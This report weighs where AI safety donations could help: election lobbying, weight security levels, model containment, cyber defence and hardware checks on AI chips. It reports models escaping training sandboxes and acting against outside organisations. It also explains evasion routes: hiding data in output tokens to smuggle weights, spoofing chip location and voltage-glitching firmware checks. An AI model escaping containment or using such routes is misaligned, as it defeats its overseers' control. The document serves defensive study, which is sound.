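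Supporters often compare the $105 million they say the AI industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 that one leading safety lobbying group spent that year. This compares a whole industry with a single organisation, and much of the industry's lobbying concerns power supplies, chip exports and government contracts. Even so, counting differently would be unlikely to close such a large gap.

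Advocacy has received a great deal of money since then. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns for AI regulation, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. That is about 5% of this year's philanthropic giving to AI safety. Advocacy still receives much less than research, but donors who rely on the 2025 figures will overestimate what additional money can achieve.

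### Industry and safety-side money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a super PAC whose main donors are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in AI, opposes strict state regulation of AI. It began with $140 million in announced commitments but raised only $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. Leading the Future (2026) reported another $25.2 million in the first quarter of 2026. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* puts the total in the PAC's filings at just under $76 million as of 14 October, so it raised only about $500,000 after March.

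The main super PAC on the other side is far smaller. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the PAC raised $4.9 million in the first half of the year and passed $4.3 million on to other committees. Anthropic employees gave $3.15 million of the $3.41 million it received in the second quarter, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei.

Most of the money on this side passes through Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows that the nonprofit supplied about $7.9 million of the $8.4 million that the network's Republican committee had raised by the end of September. Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. None of the committee's money should come from those gifts, because Anthropic gave them for public education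 and policy work and ruled out spending them on elections at any level of government.

The terms restrict what Anthropic's money can pay for, but it may still help the election work indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for polling and policy advertising, other donors' money can go to campaigns. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the group for concealing who those other donors are while asking AI companies to be more open. One donor Transformer interviewed called the arrangement "pretty standard".

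The candidate spending figures below come from two Citation Needed trackers, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The totals and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked spending for or against candidates | $37.3M in 50 races | $23.3M in 14 races |
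| Largest race | $8.2M against Alex Bores | $13.2M for Alex Bores |
| Reported midterm total | at least $54M | over $63M |
| Backed candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The two spending rows support opposite conclusions. Public First's total is self-reported and presumably includes advertising without an appeal to vote. On that broader measure, the safety side spent slightly more than its main opponent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody funds AI safety politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) rejects the division into two sides and counts Anthropic among the AI companies and investors that have together given political groups more than $180 million to get the policies they prefer.

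### What the election spending achieved

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary for a U.S. House seat in New York. One of the candidates, Bores, had written the state's AI law. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending on the race at $21.3 million. More than half of Public First's tracked candidate spending supported Bores, who lost.

Public First's defeat may also have cost the winning side money. NDTV Profit reported that after the race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future. If the objections were the reason, Public First's losing campaign helped cost its rival more than Public First had spent. A donor can't count on this happening again, since nobody planned it.

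Win rates are a poor measure of what the money did, because super PACs often back candidates who are already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also backed many candidates in safe seats. Its largest general-election spending supported a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Elon Musk spent far more, about $224 million, supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

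A candidate who wins may still not support the policies the donor wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation. The safety side also has a harder task than its opponents, because a new law has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, while opponents need to block it at only one of those steps. Public First supported Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, and both were elected, though they might have won without its help.

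Another danger is that AI safety becomes a partisan issue. Many Democrats ran against the technology industry in 2026 and won, and the party will control the House. If voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, it will be hard to get a bill the 60 votes it usually needs in the Senate. Public First has tried to avoid this. Apart from the $13.2 million for Bores, it spent about $2.4 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. But one reader of Transformer's article complained that the network was funding Republicans with no real commitment to AI safety.

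Political money can also provoke a backlash against the people who give it. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and an advertisement paid for by an AI company's staff is easy to attack even when it supports regulation. The Democratic Party will require its 2028 presidential candidates to denounce certain advertisements by super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups if they want to join official debates. The rule does not cover pure policy advertising, so it favours the kind of work that Anthropic's gifts fund. The backlash may also hurt charities. In an online discussion of AI safety lobbying, one participant said that opponents had linked advocacy groups to their funders so effectively that prominent donors became wary of federal policy work.

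Experienced staff are as scarce in policy work as in research. According to one account, the problems at the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, came partly from hiring mistakes and partly from funders setting the bar for advocacy too high. A donor can hire lobbying firms and advertising agencies within weeks, but few of their staff could tell a committee what CAISI would do with ten times its budget. Fellowships that train people to do this take a year or two, so a donor who wants such people for a budget campaign in 2028 would have to start paying for fellowships now.

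## Protecting AI models and infrastructure from attack

AI security work means stopping attackers from stealing or altering a model's weights, containing models while developers train and test them, and defending other people's software against attackers who use AI. AI companies and governments have their own reasons to pay for much of this, so a donor has to find the parts they neglect.

### Five levels of protection for model weights

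A thief who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without paying for the training. RAND (2024), an American research institute, cites a reported cost of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, but estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also remove the developer's safeguards. An intruder who alters the weights could plant a hidden fault to use later, for example in a war.

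RAND's study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, draws on interviews with 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 ways to attack the weights, including stolen passwords, bribes and armed break-ins. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by which attackers a system at each level should probably keep out. Each level adds to the protections of the one below.

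| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and only through restricted software |
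| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations that the most capable states put first | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, since excellent software does nothing about an engineer who takes a bribe.

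Some protections exploit the size of the weights. A model with a trillion parameters fills about two terabytes. If hardware lets out only one megabit per second, copying the whole model takes 185 days. The same limit allows about 30,000 tokens of ordinary output per second, enough for a few hundred users at a time. A research team could work within that, but a popular chatbot would need far more. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would seriously harm it without stopping thieves.

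The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top levels. Opinions ranged from the view that SL3 protections would stop anyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either extreme is right, spending on SL5 would achieve little.

AI companies don't say publicly which level they have reached. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a project on SL5, estimated in a talk that most leading companies were then finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, while a few were well behind (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*).

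### What the highest level would take

Thiergart's project, the SL5 Task Force, wants American AI companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The project operates inside a charity, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan defenses against an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

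In the draft's design, the weights sit in enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Only tested and signed code can run there, so researchers can't experiment by typing in new commands. Two people have to approve any critical operation on the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site, and large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

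The draft focuses on measures that take years to arrange, such as shielded buildings, vetted staff and chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Companies have to request such chips while the manufacturer is still planning the design.

RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". A year later, Thiergart wondered whether a company could run models at that level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which philanthropists helped fund, concludes that this is possible with proven technology. The proposed sites would only run finished models. They would have limited connections and fixed software, and few people could enter, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

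That is real progress, but it leaves out the work that most needs protection. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have in mind a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research by themselves, and such a company has to train and change its models constantly. The draft also leaves open whether private employers can vet staff well enough, whether software can detect training data that an attacker has poisoned, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the best state hackers.

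Published cost estimates are limited. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the US government start with small pilot sites and then build full-scale ones for "tens of billions" of dollars. Even $20 billion exceeds twelve years of philanthropic giving to AI safety at the 2026 rate. Presumably, most of the money would pay for buildings and chips that somebody would have bought anyway, so the added cost of security would be lower, but Nevo doesn't estimate it separately.

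### Containing models during training and tests

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began a series of disclosures about AI models reaching real outside systems during training or testing. OpenAI had meant the models involved in the break-in to stay in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running untrusted software. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions against outside organisations, including some US government websites. According to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, this prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. On 20 September, a configuration mistake let another OpenAI model get out and reach an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

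OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that they now train on an "offline world" of stored web pages instead of the live internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the wider system, in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before its public release. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. Once people use the model for ordinary work, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment.

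OpenAI also had teams of its strongest models attack its research systems. The models found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. In an October statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the models found no easy way to escape that its monitors would have missed. They also found new flaws in the software that isolates models, and OpenAI used the results to strengthen its defences.

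AI agents are well suited to testing containment. An escape attempt either succeeds or fails, so nobody has to spend hours judging the agents' ideas. But a failed attempt shows only that these agents found no way out in the time they had, and a more capable model might find one. OpenAI also ran the tests itself and chose what to report. Thiergart doubts that any design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, and values containment as a way to gain time.

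Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research by August. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covered. At that rate, monitoring $1 billion of computing costs $200 million, more than twice what the British and American government testing centres spend in a year.

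OpenAI made all these changes within four months of an embarrassing break-in. A donor who had offered in June to pay for them would mostly have saved OpenAI money, unless the offer had led OpenAI to make them before the break-in.

### Defending other people's software

In April 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software before attackers had similar tools. Dan Jarvis, Britain's security minister, said the model had found critical flaws that people and automatic tools had missed for more than two decades, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but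 was less sure how much the model helped to find them.

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone writes a fix and they install it. RAND describes a ransomware campaign between 2015 and 2018 that relied on flaws that became known between 2010 and 2012. Computer Weekly's report on Jarvis's speech likewise attributes most of companies' exposure to missed updates and a lack of basic measures such as multifactor login. If AI finds flaws faster than organisations can install the fixes, publishing the fixes may help attackers for a while by showing them where the flaws are.

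The British government is spending heavily on this problem. Its October 2026 Budget provides £60 million for the first phase of a National Cyber Shield, on top of £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in national infrastructure. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the shield as a programme to build AI agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks. HM Treasury has reserved £25 million of the £60 million for a challenge fund to support British AI and security firms.

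Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, puts the two programmes at a combined $170 million and thinks their success will depend on execution as well as technology. The head of a security training company told Professional Security that nobody yet knows when the tools will be ready or how far they will act without human oversight. The executive added that many attacks start with human error, which better software only partly prevents.

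The $170 million is about a tenth of what philanthropists are giving to AI safety in 2026, and it comes from one country. Banks and software companies also pay for their own defence because break-ins cost them money. A donor who adds $10 million to general cyber defence will probably make very little difference.

### Where a donor's money adds something

Open-source software, which anyone can use and modify for free, is the best candidate for additional funding in general cyber defence. Companies that depend on it can leave the upkeep to others, and many projects have only a few maintainers. AI tools are making this upkeep more urgent. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to TNW's *PHP rushes out emergency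 patches*.

At $300,000 each, 100 full-time maintainers would cost $30 million a year. Some of their work would also help contain AI models, because AI companies build parts of their research systems from open-source software. OpenAI contributed fixes to such software after its agents found flaws in it, and those fixes help any company that uses the same code. But much of the benefit would come from preventing ordinary crime. A donor who cares mainly about AI catastrophes should favour the software that AI companies use to isolate and monitor models.

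Standards are cheap by comparison. The SL5 draft has six named authors, who would cost $1.8 million a year at the same rate. NIST (2026) put the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI on the agenda of its July workshop on data-centre security, though that is still a long way from adoption. NIST has also published draft guidance for AI data centres. The guidance is voluntary, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that NIST's security publications have often become part of what regulators expect.

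AI data centres need their own security standards because ordinary ones don't suit them well. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that monitoring methods designed for office networks may not cope with the volume of data in an AI cluster. Operators may also hesitate to shut down a cluster they suspect is compromised, because downtime wastes expensive computing time.

Shared research can be cheap as well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) presents a design for a gateway that blocks hidden channels in the data leaving a cluster. It estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Five engineers for four months would cost $500,000. No company has much reason to develop such a device for its rivals, but all of them could use an open design.

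Outside testers need both money and permission from AI companies. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some get only days with a new model, and that they often share a single connection with a usage cap. The computing power for large security tests is also becoming too expensive for them. A donor can pay for the computing power, but only the company can grant more time or lift the cap. Redwood's work on the Hugging Face breach shows that a company will sometimes let a donor-funded group investigate, at least after something has gone wrong.

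Subsidizing security inside AI companies makes sense in theory. Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on it. Much of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model would fall on other people, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. But a company has a strong incentive to tell a donor that it would skip a measure without a subsidy, and the donor can rarely check whether that's true.

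The sums can also be far more than a donor can afford. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. At that rate, $100 million would compensate the owner for about ten weeks of delay from building more securely, or about one week at a site ten times the size. A detailed design for a shared pilot site looks like a better use of the money, because several companies and the government could learn from it.

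### Engineers, buildings and slower research

Few security engineers have done this kind of work. RAND's security level 3 (SL3) calls for a team with experience of state-backed hackers, and SL4 calls for people who have dealt with intelligence agencies and can find previously unknown flaws. Many of these people work for governments or large technology companies.

The SL5 Task Force relies on about 100 specialists, including security engineers from the AI companies, so a larger grant for standards could take up the time of people protecting today's models. Ten groups of 20 experienced engineers, at $500,000 per engineer, would cost $100 million a year, or about 6% of current philanthropic giving. Recruiting all 200 within a year would be hard without drawing many from the companies' security teams.

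AI may ease the shortage. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that tools built around its models had made the company far more secure than people alone could have. An outside group would need equally strong models to get the same help, but companies restrict access to them because attackers want them too.

Vetting is harder to speed up with money. Thiergart thinks that US government clearances take too long for the AI industry and that companies can't replace the many technical staff who aren't American citizens. The SL5 draft therefore describes five grades of private vetting, from basic checks to interviews with the candidate and people who know them. It says stronger checks may need government involvement, perhaps including a new law.

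Money for data centre security designs and standards is better spent early than saved until an intelligence explosion. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that protections are simpler and cheaper if builders include them from the start, and that some are impossible to add later. Companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres that are not on course to withstand attacks by the most capable states. A standard finished in 2027 would influence more of those buildings than a better one finished in 2030.

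Tighter security also slows research. Thiergart says that dividing information among staff as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that completely isolating data centres would practically require moving research teams into them, and doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

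OpenAI's use of stored copies of the web is a compromise, since the models lose their live connection but researchers can stay where they are. For SL5, Nevo proposes developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them, which slows companies little in the meantime. Somebody still has to make that decision in time, and the tightest measures will be most burdensome when companies are racing to build the models that most need protection.

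### Security and secrecy

Security measures against spies can also limit scrutiny of the organisation they protect. RAND's list of measures for SL4 includes putting leak prevention ahead of an organisation's other goals. The SL5 draft adds close monitoring of the most trusted staff and restrictions that continue after they leave. It also reproduces NIST's advice on insider threats, which lists disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues as possible warning signs. An employee who keeps objecting that a model is unsafe could easily fit that description.

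Outside researchers would find access harder too. Interpretability work on the protected models has to happen inside the enclaves, where code needs approval before it runs. Visitors without the highest level of vetting need a constant escort. Someone like Greenblatt, who worked with employee-level access to Anthropic's models, could probably get much less done under those rules.

A company can guard its model weights without much secrecy about risk. The weights are an enormous file, which the company can lock away while publishing its test results and letting staff talk to regulators. Security conflicts more with openness about risk when a company wants to protect its ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some valuable techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Protecting those means controlling what researchers say and write, and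 a company could use the same rules to suppress an embarrassing safety finding.

Good security could also make it less risky for a company to let outsiders study its models, if they work through an interface that prevents copying. Donors who fund standards could ask for such an interface, a process for vetting independent testers, and a protected way for staff to report dangers to the government. These provisions will be easiest to add while the SL5 standard is still at version 0.1.

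## How hardware could verify or limit the use of AI chips

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features built into or around an AI chip to report, verify or limit its use. They could give a regulator or a rival government some information about what a data centre's owner is doing inside it, which securing the data centre against attackers does not provide.

### Why chips are a point of control

Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset in minutes, but leading AI chips require a supply chain that a few firms dominate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large clusters use enough power to be detectable, that export controls can keep chips from particular buyers, and that the number of operations a chip performs is a rough measure of what it can train.

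Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of their top speed, 1,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would need almost ten months to reach that threshold, while 100,000 would need three days. A government that knew where the big clusters were and what they were running would know who could train such a model quickly. Developers currently report their own operation counts, and Ansari found that the EU, Britain and the United States all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

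*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that export controls have to be very broad to work, which hurts American firms, and proposed mechanisms on the chips themselves. RAND studied similar ideas at about the same time, including chips that can exchange data quickly only within a fixed group. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) then broke the problem down for a treaty into four checks, and no single device does all of them. Inspectors would have to check that an operator's reports are accurate, that the reported work obeys the rules, that the known chips do no unreported work, and that there are no secret chips elsewhere.

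### Locating a chip from signal delay

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and times the reply to estimate how far away it is. The server's operator learns roughly where the chip is but nothing about its work.

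Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal travels faster. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond, so the limit is 1,000 km if the signal travelled by fibre all the way.

Network delays make this limit less useful. Suppose a chip is 600 km away and replies over direct fibre in 6 milliseconds. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip must be within 900 km. If congestion adds 10 milliseconds, the limit grows to 2,400 km, which rules out much less. Delay can't make a distant chip look near, though. A chip 5,000 km away needs at least 33 milliseconds to reply, and its owner can only make that longer. A regulator can therefore set a maximum reply time and investigate any chip that exceeds it.

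IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* uses a landmark in Osaka to show how signal delay limits where a chip can be. A signal from Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so at fibre speed the chip must be within 933 km, which rules out China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, so the chip could be in China. Using the speed of light in a vacuum is safer against an owner with a radio or laser link, but it raises the Tokyo limit to 1,400 km. Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, so an honest owner in Tokyo would fail the test. IAPS tried real delay times and thought honest owners might fail in more than half of cases. More landmarks near the chips would reduce the problem.

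Systems that estimate a chip's position by combining delays from several landmarks are easier to fool. IAPS cites attacks that used added delays to shift the apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Renting a private fibre line also defeats a system that assumes ordinary internet congestion, though it doesn't beat a limit based on the speed of light. An attacker who controls the landmarks can report false times.

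The most direct way for an owner to make a distant chip appear near a landmark is to extract the chip's key, put it in an ordinary computer beside the landmark, and run the real chip abroad. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by quirks of its hardware, which are harder to move to another machine than a key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

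Signal delay also can't be used to locate a chip packed in a crate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that the US government pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby embassy or consulate. Staff would have to check that the chips were genuine because, according to a 2026 US indictment, smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers.

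### Signed reports of what a chip is running

Attestation could help a regulator check what a chip is doing, which its location doesn't show. It is a signed report of the software on a machine. When the machine starts, its hardware computes a hash of that software (a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character) and signs it with a secret key. An outsider then compares the hash with that of an approved program. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips combine attestation with a sealed environment that protects data in use, even from the cloud company that runs the machine.

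Companies are trying to extend this to a model's entire training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a method in which the hardware signs a record of the first software loaded and all the code and data that follow. An auditor with the full logs can confirm that these chips ran this code on this data. The auditor would also see the developer's trade secrets, unless a trusted program checked the logs instead and reported only the result.

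A signed report covers only the work the owner chose to record. It doesn't stop the owner from running other software on the same chips at another time. An owner with physical access may also be able to forge a report by loading unauthorized firmware (the low-level software that controls a device). Chips normally run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but a brief change in voltage during the signature check can make a false signature pass. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check.

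Electrical measurements are a second source of evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's own software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the current flowing into an H200 chip while it trained models, answered users' requests and did unrelated work. Some recordings included training hidden in work the operator had declared as answering requests. Ansari reports that, in cooperative data centres, software using power and other measurements has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work.

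### Licences that expire

Licences give a regulator a way to act on these reports. The regulator signs a licence that allows one chip to run for a set time or number of operations. The chip checks the signature, counts down and stops when the licence runs out. If each request for a new licence includes a fresh random number, the owner can't reuse an old licence. A renewal request shows only that someone still wants to use the chip, but the regulator can refuse to renew until the owner has passed a location check or produced signed logs.

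*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support such licences within a year through a firmware update, if they have certain common security features. One necessary protection stops the owner from reinstalling older firmware that doesn't require a licence. The H100 appears to have this protection, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it probably isn't secure enough and that new chips may be needed.

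Firmware also gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each new chip, each of which would check the licence separately. According to Ansari, a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion on an H100, or 0.5%. Each block would control some logic that the chip needs, so disabling one would gain an attacker very little. An attacker who stole the regulator's signing key could still unlock every chip at once. Requiring several parties to sign each licence would reduce that danger and prevent any one of them from authorising chips alone.

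### Limits on linking chips together

Another approach makes it hard to combine many chips but doesn't restrict what each chip can do. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates constantly. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one full set of updates is 140 gigabytes. The fastest links between H100s carry 900 gigabytes a second and could move that in about 0.16 seconds. A link capped at 1 gigabyte a second would take more than two minutes for each set. A rule could allow fast links within a group of, say, 64 chips and cap all traffic out of the group, which would hardly affect most small users.

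Encryption can prevent chips from exchanging readable data outside an approved group. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, the owner declares which chips will communicate. A security processor beside each chip creates a key for its outgoing data and sends that key only to the approved chips, so any other chip that receives the data can't read it. In one version, an outside authority approves each list and so learns the size and layout of every cluster, but not what the cluster computes. In another, each processor uses its own table of keys, and nobody outside learns anything.

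An attacker who breaks one security processor can read everything that other chips send to it. An easier way around the limit is for the owner of several small groups of chips to exchange updates between them less often. If the groups exchanged updates once every 500 steps, a two-minute wait for each exchange would add only about a quarter of a second per step. Ansari lists such distributed training among the main threats to controls on computing power. The limit would need to be low enough to hinder this training but high enough to allow ordinary work across groups.

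### Devices that watch network traffic

Inspectors who distrust the chips can monitor the data centre's cables instead. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing the gateway mentioned in the previous section on every connection between a data centre and the outside world.

The gateway computes a hash of the data that passes through and sends only the hashes to the inspector. A passive splitter in the cable to the inspector gives the operator a copy of what is sent, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaking. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same result. The operator can't substitute other data, because its hash would be different. If 0.1% of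 the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

This shows that the data leaving the building came from declared work. Secret work could still happen inside, but its results would be hard to get out. The gateway therefore has to block hidden messages. It overwrites unused parts of each packet and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither their labels nor their timing can carry a code.

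The largest remaining gap is the AI's own answers. Because of small rounding differences, a repeated computation may not give the same words, so inspectors have to tolerate slight variation. An operator could use that variation to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second and smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable computation would close this gap, and some AI software already achieves it under fixed conditions. Someone would also have to check that the building had no hidden radio or unlisted cable.

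### A trusted processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would combine most of these functions in one device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which a small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything else, and an enclosure protects both from tampering. The processor can monitor the data and instructions that enter and leave the chip, and can encrypt or block them.

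Suppose two countries agree to limit the number of operations anyone can use to train a model. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip and shares a signed count with the others in the cluster. Together they produce a signed statement that the total was below the limit. The other country learns this without seeing the exact total, the code or the data. The processors could also be set to halt training at the limit.

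The owner alone could choose the rules, or every change could require approval from a group of governments. The processor might stop the chip unless it received an approved update about every three months. To convince countries that the device had no back door, its makers would publish the design and let experts take apart randomly chosen samples.

The enclosure needed depends on the purpose. If inspectors only want to verify past use, a seal that shows tampering is enough, because a broken seal reveals cheating. But an owner who doesn't mind being caught could break the seal and keep using the chip. To prevent this, the enclosure has to detect the intrusion and destroy its secret keys, and perhaps the chip too, for example by altering millions of tiny fuses. It also has to let out the heat of a chip that can draw 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the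 best current enclosures, but the cost per chip is unknown, and a cheater would need to open thousands.

Even with a perfect enclosure, the processor can't determine how people will use a result. For example, a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user means to fix them or exploit them. The system also has no effect on chips outside it.

### New chips or existing ones

Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip lets it monitor the chip's work best and makes it hardest to remove, but this approach is slow to take effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs. Older chips would then remain useful for leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer began in January 2027, that period would end between late 2030 and late 2034.

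Fitting a device to existing chips is faster than building one into new chips and needs less help from the chip's designer. The most promising place is the network card, which already handles data between servers and which operators can replace. But the card isn't on the faster links between chips in the same server, and an attacker can separate it from the chip more easily than a built-in part, so the enclosure would have to prevent that. Firmware and software changes are the quickest option, but they depend on whatever security the chip already has.

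By late 2026, the technologies had reached very different stages.

| Mechanism | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location from signal delay | In use through NVIDIA's software |
| Signed reports of software | In current chips, though full training records are still in development |
| Identifying chips by hardware quirks | Small proof of concept |
| Checking work from electrical measurements | Prototype |
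| Expiring licences for AI chips | Published designs |
| Encrypted limits on cluster size | Proposed, using encryption that network cards already have |
| Traffic gateway | Design and a slow software simulation |
| FlexHEG | Proposed, with a partial prototype that measures power |

NVIDIA's location tool has spread quickly. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it before release as optional software that would locate chips using their security features and the delay in their communication with NVIDIA's servers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool, Fleet Intelligence, now covers more than 100,000 chips and that NVIDIA will require some overseas cloud companies to use it. A smuggler is unlikely to install it voluntarily, so it mainly lets honest owners show where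 their chips are. A registry of all exported chips would make the missing ones easier to identify.

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed. For example, CNAS estimates that a secure way to count operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in so few firms. For an earlier agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material. Experts can defeat some of these seals, but they would struggle to do so unnoticed across much of a data centre.

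## Whether more money would produce working chip mechanisms

Turning these designs into working devices is an engineering job. Supporters think it depends more on money, and less on rare research talent, than most AI safety work does. So far donors have spent too little to show whether that is right.

### What donors have paid for

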